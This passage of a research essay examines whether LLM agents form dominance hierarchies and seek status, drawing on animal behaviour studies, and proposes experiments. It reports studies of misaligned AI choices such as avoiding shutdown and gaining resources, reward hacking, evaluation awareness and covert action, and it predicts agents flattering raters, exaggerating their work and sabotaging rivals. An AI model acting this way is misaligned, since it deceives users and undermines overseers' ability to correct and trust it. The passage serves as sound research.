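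Mollies are still aggressive. *Behavioral responses of a clonal fish to perceived predation risk* reports that they recognise sister clones and are more aggressive towards other lineages. *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions* found lasting differences in behaviour among genetically identical fish. Copies of a language model may also come to behave differently once they have read different messages. They can also have more reason to compete than clonal fish do, because sharing weights does not give them shared interests. For example, ten copies negotiating for ten customers have as much to compete over as ten different models would.

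If developers erase one agent's memory of a dominance relationship, the other agent will still remember it. A subordinate that forgets its defeats may challenge the dominant agent again, but the dominant agent may refuse to yield, and the old relationship could return quickly. The relationship should disappear only if both agents forget it and no shared log records who yielded.

Many agents also exist for a single job, which limits what rank is worth to them. Suppose two equally matched rivals each lose 3 units by fighting, and the winner then gains 1 unit at every later meeting. Each has an even chance of winning, so fighting is worthwhile only if they will meet more than six times afterward (0.5 × 6 = 3). An agent with five meetings left should avoid the contest, but a purchasing agent with a lasting memory and hundreds of meetings ahead has reason to fight.

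Finally, unlike stags, agents usually pursue goals that someone else has set. A company can instruct its agent to give way to an important supplier, or replace an agent that is winning too aggressively. Predictions about such agents therefore have to start from what their owners reward.

### Three predictions

The conditions lead to different predictions for three common arrangements:

| | Copies sharing one task | Agents of rival firms that meet repeatedly | Agents kept or replaced by ratings |
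|---|---|---|---|
| Resource one agent can monopolise | Sometimes, such as turns or files | Yes, such as delivery slots | The places that remain |
| Conflicting interests | Few, if the score is shared | Many | Many, if ratings are relative |
| Costly conflict | Wasted turns | Failed deals | Depends on penalties for sabotage |
| Repeated meetings and recognition | Within one job | Yes, if names and memories last | Often the agents never meet |
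| Others who reward standing | Rarely | Sometimes, such as customers | Yes, the raters |
| **Prediction** | **Leaders without dominance** | **Stable yielding or turn-taking** | **Prestige-seeking and self-promotion** |

When copies share a task, one should sometimes become the leader, but it should give up the role without resistance. The groundwater teams and the agents in the July incident already fit this prediction, so they can't serve as a new test of it. A better test would give each copy its own score and credit only the first to submit an answer. Some copies should then consistently yield to others, or the copies should take turns, and either pattern should fade when they share a score again. The prediction would be wrong if copies guarded a post even when this lowered their shared score.

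Agents of rival firms are the most likely to form dominance relationships. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect agents to trade with one another on a large scale, in an economy closely connected to the human one. Suppose the agents of two delivery firms bargain every morning over a loading bay. The eight o'clock slot is worth 4 to each firm, and if neither agent gives way, both firms miss deliveries and lose 10. If the firms can bear such losses equally well, agents with memory should take turns, which earns each firm 2 a day on average. If one firm can bear them much more easily, its agent should get the slot on most days and the other should stop contesting it.

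Such a relationship should depend more on the firm than on the agent. If the stronger firm replaced its agent with a different model under the same name, the rival should continue to yield. A second loading bay nearby should end the relationship, just as being able to leave seems to weaken ranks in animals.

Agents that are kept or replaced according to their ratings should mostly seek prestige with the raters. Suppose a company runs twenty customer-service agents and replaces the two with the lowest ratings each month. The agents may never meet, so none can learn to yield to another. They are more likely to flatter customers and exaggerate their own work. Replacing the bottom two also gives each agent a reason to spoil its rivals' work, which it would not have if the company kept every agent above a fixed score. The company could produce such behaviour even in agents that have no wish to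 survive, by keeping the ones that behave this way.

*The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) tested a similar case by having language models debate under threat of elimination and scoring them for several kinds of excessive competition. On open research questions, a group of four leading models scored 1.69 for puffery, meaning exaggerated praise of their own work, and 0.31 for aggressiveness. These scores fit the prediction, although the two scales may not be comparable. If forging a rating costs a few cents, as Xiong and colleagues found, fake reviews could also become an easier way to gain rank than good work or fighting.

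### Where the two accounts disagree

All three predictions assume that agents respond to what rank brings them. The text account predicts something different in three situations.

One test compares base models with reward-trained ones. If status-seeking comes from pretraining text, a base model that continues a story about a vacant post should already write agents who compete for it. If it comes from reward, it should grow during reinforcement learning on tasks where higher rank brings more reward, and shrink on tasks where it does not. The comparison is hard to interpret because a capable model can work out from its instructions that a post is useful without ever having been rewarded for holding one.

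The accounts also lead to different predictions about symbols. In human writing, the title "director" has long been a sign of rank, but a blue marker almost never has. If both bring the same benefits, an agent that follows incentives should seek them equally, while one that follows text should prefer the title. The predictions differ most when high rank does an agent more harm than good, because an agent driven by incentives should then avoid the title, while one driven by text should still seek it.

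### An experiment that crosses cue with payoff

A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of two or more factors, could measure both influences at once. Four copies of a model work on separate problems, each with its own score and 20 turns to submit answers. Before starting, each copy may give up one turn to apply for a position, and a program picks one applicant at random. The position has no duties and gives its holder no power over the others.

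In half the groups the position is called "director", and in the other half its holder gets a blue marker. Within each half, the position adds five turns, changes nothing or takes away five turns. Applying uses up one turn, so it is worthwhile only when the position adds five. In that case, even if all four agents apply, each gains a quarter of a turn on average (5/4 − 1). The experimenter measures how often agents apply.

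The percentages below are invented. They illustrate what each account might predict:

| Position | Effect on the holder | Text only | Incentives only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director | Gains 5 turns | 60% | 70% | 85% |
| Director | Nothing | 60% | 5% | 35% |
| Director | Loses 5 turns | 60% | 5% | 20% |
| Blue marker | Gains 5 turns | 10% | 70% | 65% |
| Blue marker | Nothing | 10% | 5% | 10% |
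| Blue marker | Loses 5 turns | 10% | 5% | 5% |

The effect of the cue is the average difference between the director rows and the blue-marker rows. In these invented results, it is 50 percentage points for text alone, 0 for incentives alone and 20 for the mixture. The effect of the payoff is the average difference between gaining and losing five turns. It is 0 points for text alone, 65 for incentives alone and 62.5 for the mixture. In the mixture, the payoff has the larger effect, but one agent in five still applies for the director title when it would lose five turns by getting it.

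With 100 groups per combination and one agent counted per group, a difference such as 35% versus 10% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Counting all four agents in a group as independent would overstate the precision if they could read one another's messages.

Applying for a position shows status-seeking but not dominance. In a second stage, the experimenter could give the holder first choice of a scarce tool and record who yields, whether anyone challenges the holder, and whether the holder resists replacement. Stating the payoffs in the prompt tests an agent's reasoning more than its training. To test the effect of training, the experimenter could compare saved versions of one model, as in the coordinator experiment.

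### Changing what models read

The most direct test of the text account is to change the text. Nobody has yet done this with writing about status, but several groups have done it with writing about how AI systems behave.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. They then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning that it went against the developers' wishes but would help an AI gain resources, avoid shutdown or pursue some other goal.

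| What the model had read about AI | Misaligned choices | On topics the added documents did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Training text therefore had a large effect, though removing most writing about AI still left many misaligned choices. The effect partly survived post-training. When a prompt also asked the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. The model trained on text about misbehaving AI, however, also did better than the ordinary one. The tests used single questions and small models, and post-training included no reinforcement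 learning on tasks.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a test with such reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained copies of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of the same documents during midtraining, the stage just before post-training. Copies trained on documents about good AI behaviour still differed from those trained on documents about bad AI behaviour when asked questions like those in the documents, though by less than in the earlier study. Their average scores did not differ significantly on tests where they acted as agents.

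Text may have more influence when it tells a model how to interpret later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a small model documents that explained the same taste in cheese differently. The first copy's documents attributed it to a preference for affordable things, and the second's to a preference for American things. The researchers then trained both copies on identical conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper art and transport, and the second favoured pro-American political views. If a model is rewarded for taking charge, what it has read could similarly affect whether it learns to help the team or to seek rank.

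A few contrary training examples can undo this. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had models choose ships for trading runs. They first trained a model on documents to make it follow a charter of rules instead of maximising profit. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which both aims led to the same choice. When the aims later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut that to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

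The researchers also varied how much the model had to give up to follow the charter. As the sacrifice grew, the original model kept following the charter, but the model given the 164 contrary examples followed it less and less. The status experiment uses the same idea in the versions where an agent must give up turns for a title. In a different model, using reinforcement learning instead of training on example answers reduced the documents' effect from 34 percentage points to 8.

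*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found a similar gap between what a model says and how it learns. A model that reward hacks earns its reward by cheating, for example by ending a program before the tests run, and models that learn to do this can start to misbehave in other ways too. To try to prevent this, the researchers had a model read about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model came to speak well of reward hacking, but after learning to cheat it misbehaved more than models that had not read the documents. Documents that instead linked reward hacking to ethical views the model had not previously associated with it did change what the model learned.

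These experiments suggest that text has a strong effect when later training is ambiguous or consists of examples to imitate, and a weaker one when reinforcement learning rewards something else. For status-seeking, text probably supplies the first tendencies, and reward increasingly determines which survive. But the experiments changed what models had read about AI, not about human rank, which is too common in human writing to filter out. Jose and Stastny found that new associations are easier to teach than old ones are to remove, so a more practical test would teach a new one. An experimenter could train one copy of a model on documents in which agents with blue markers receive deference, and another on documents in which the markers mean nothing. If only the first copy then applied for a marker that brought no extra turns, the text would be the reason.

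### What could distort the results

An agent might apply to be director because the experimenter seems to want it to play an ambitious character. The prompt should therefore describe the position without giving the agents personalities, and state that they are free not to apply. Another version could tell the agents to play modest characters. If almost none of them then applied for the title, the original applicants were probably playing a role that the model could easily drop.

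Models may also recognise that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all the models it examined distinguished tests from real use in at least some of their layers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that an outside evaluator declined to assess one model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Researchers disagree about how much this recognition changes behaviour. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly in one study, but had at most small effects on open models' answers in another.

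A model that suspects it is being tested for power-seeking might decline every position. If this lowers all six percentages equally, the differences between them will not change. But the word "director" may raise more suspicion than a blue marker does, which would hide part of the text effect. Placing the choice inside ordinary work and measuring suspicion separately for each combination would both help.

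Researchers often use another model as a judge to classify messages, and it can find dominance that isn't there. For example, "please hold while I finish this" can look like an order or a courtesy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 messages are real attempts to dominate. A judge that catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 67 messages, 49 of them by mistake. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by counting which agents gave up a turn or a file. When they need a judge, they can remove names and titles from the messages first and check a sample of the classifications by hand.

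Researchers' words can mislead them as well. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on whether AI systems scheme with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. It argues that both fields invited motivated reasoning and exaggerated publicity, but does not claim that AI scheming is unlikely. Work on status is open to the same criticism. Barkett, for example, measured how often a model moved its rating towards its partner's, then warned that "status-seeking behavior" could lead to deception.

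*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) again goes beyond its data when it concludes that karma, a running total of community approval, is a robust sign of trust. It found a correlation of 0.43 between agents' karma and their follower counts, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. Agents that others see more often would probably gain both followers and karma even if nobody trusted them.

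### Whether to borrow from the study of animals

*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) argues more broadly against describing language models in human terms. It cites the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's warning that such language misleads when we lose control of its connotations. Animal terms carry the same risk. "Dominance" suggests aggression and a wish to prevail, but the delivery agents may have neither. Economists would say that one firm has more bargaining power, which explains the daily concession without animal terms. Measures of rank also require distinct, lasting individuals, whereas an agent can lose its memory, switch to a different model or write both sides of a conversation.

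Yet ethologists have spent decades correcting the same mistakes. They learned to define dominance by who yields in repeated conflicts, to treat it as a relation between two individuals, and to distinguish it from leadership and motive. Researchers using these methods would have caught several of the errors described here. Economists have good tools for studying bargaining between two parties, but they have paid less attention to why ranks so often form a linear order or pass to newcomers.

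The methods can be more powerful with agents than with animals. Chase and colleagues could never restore their fish to exactly the same state, but an experimenter can restart the same agents from identical memories a hundred times and change only the order in which they first meet.

The terms are worth keeping only where researchers also report the behaviour behind them. If one agent gives up its turn to another in 18 of 20 conflicts, a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about four times in 10,000. That pattern, unlike a transcript in which one agent merely sounds bossy, is good evidence of a dominance relationship under the definition used for animals, regardless of what either agent wants.
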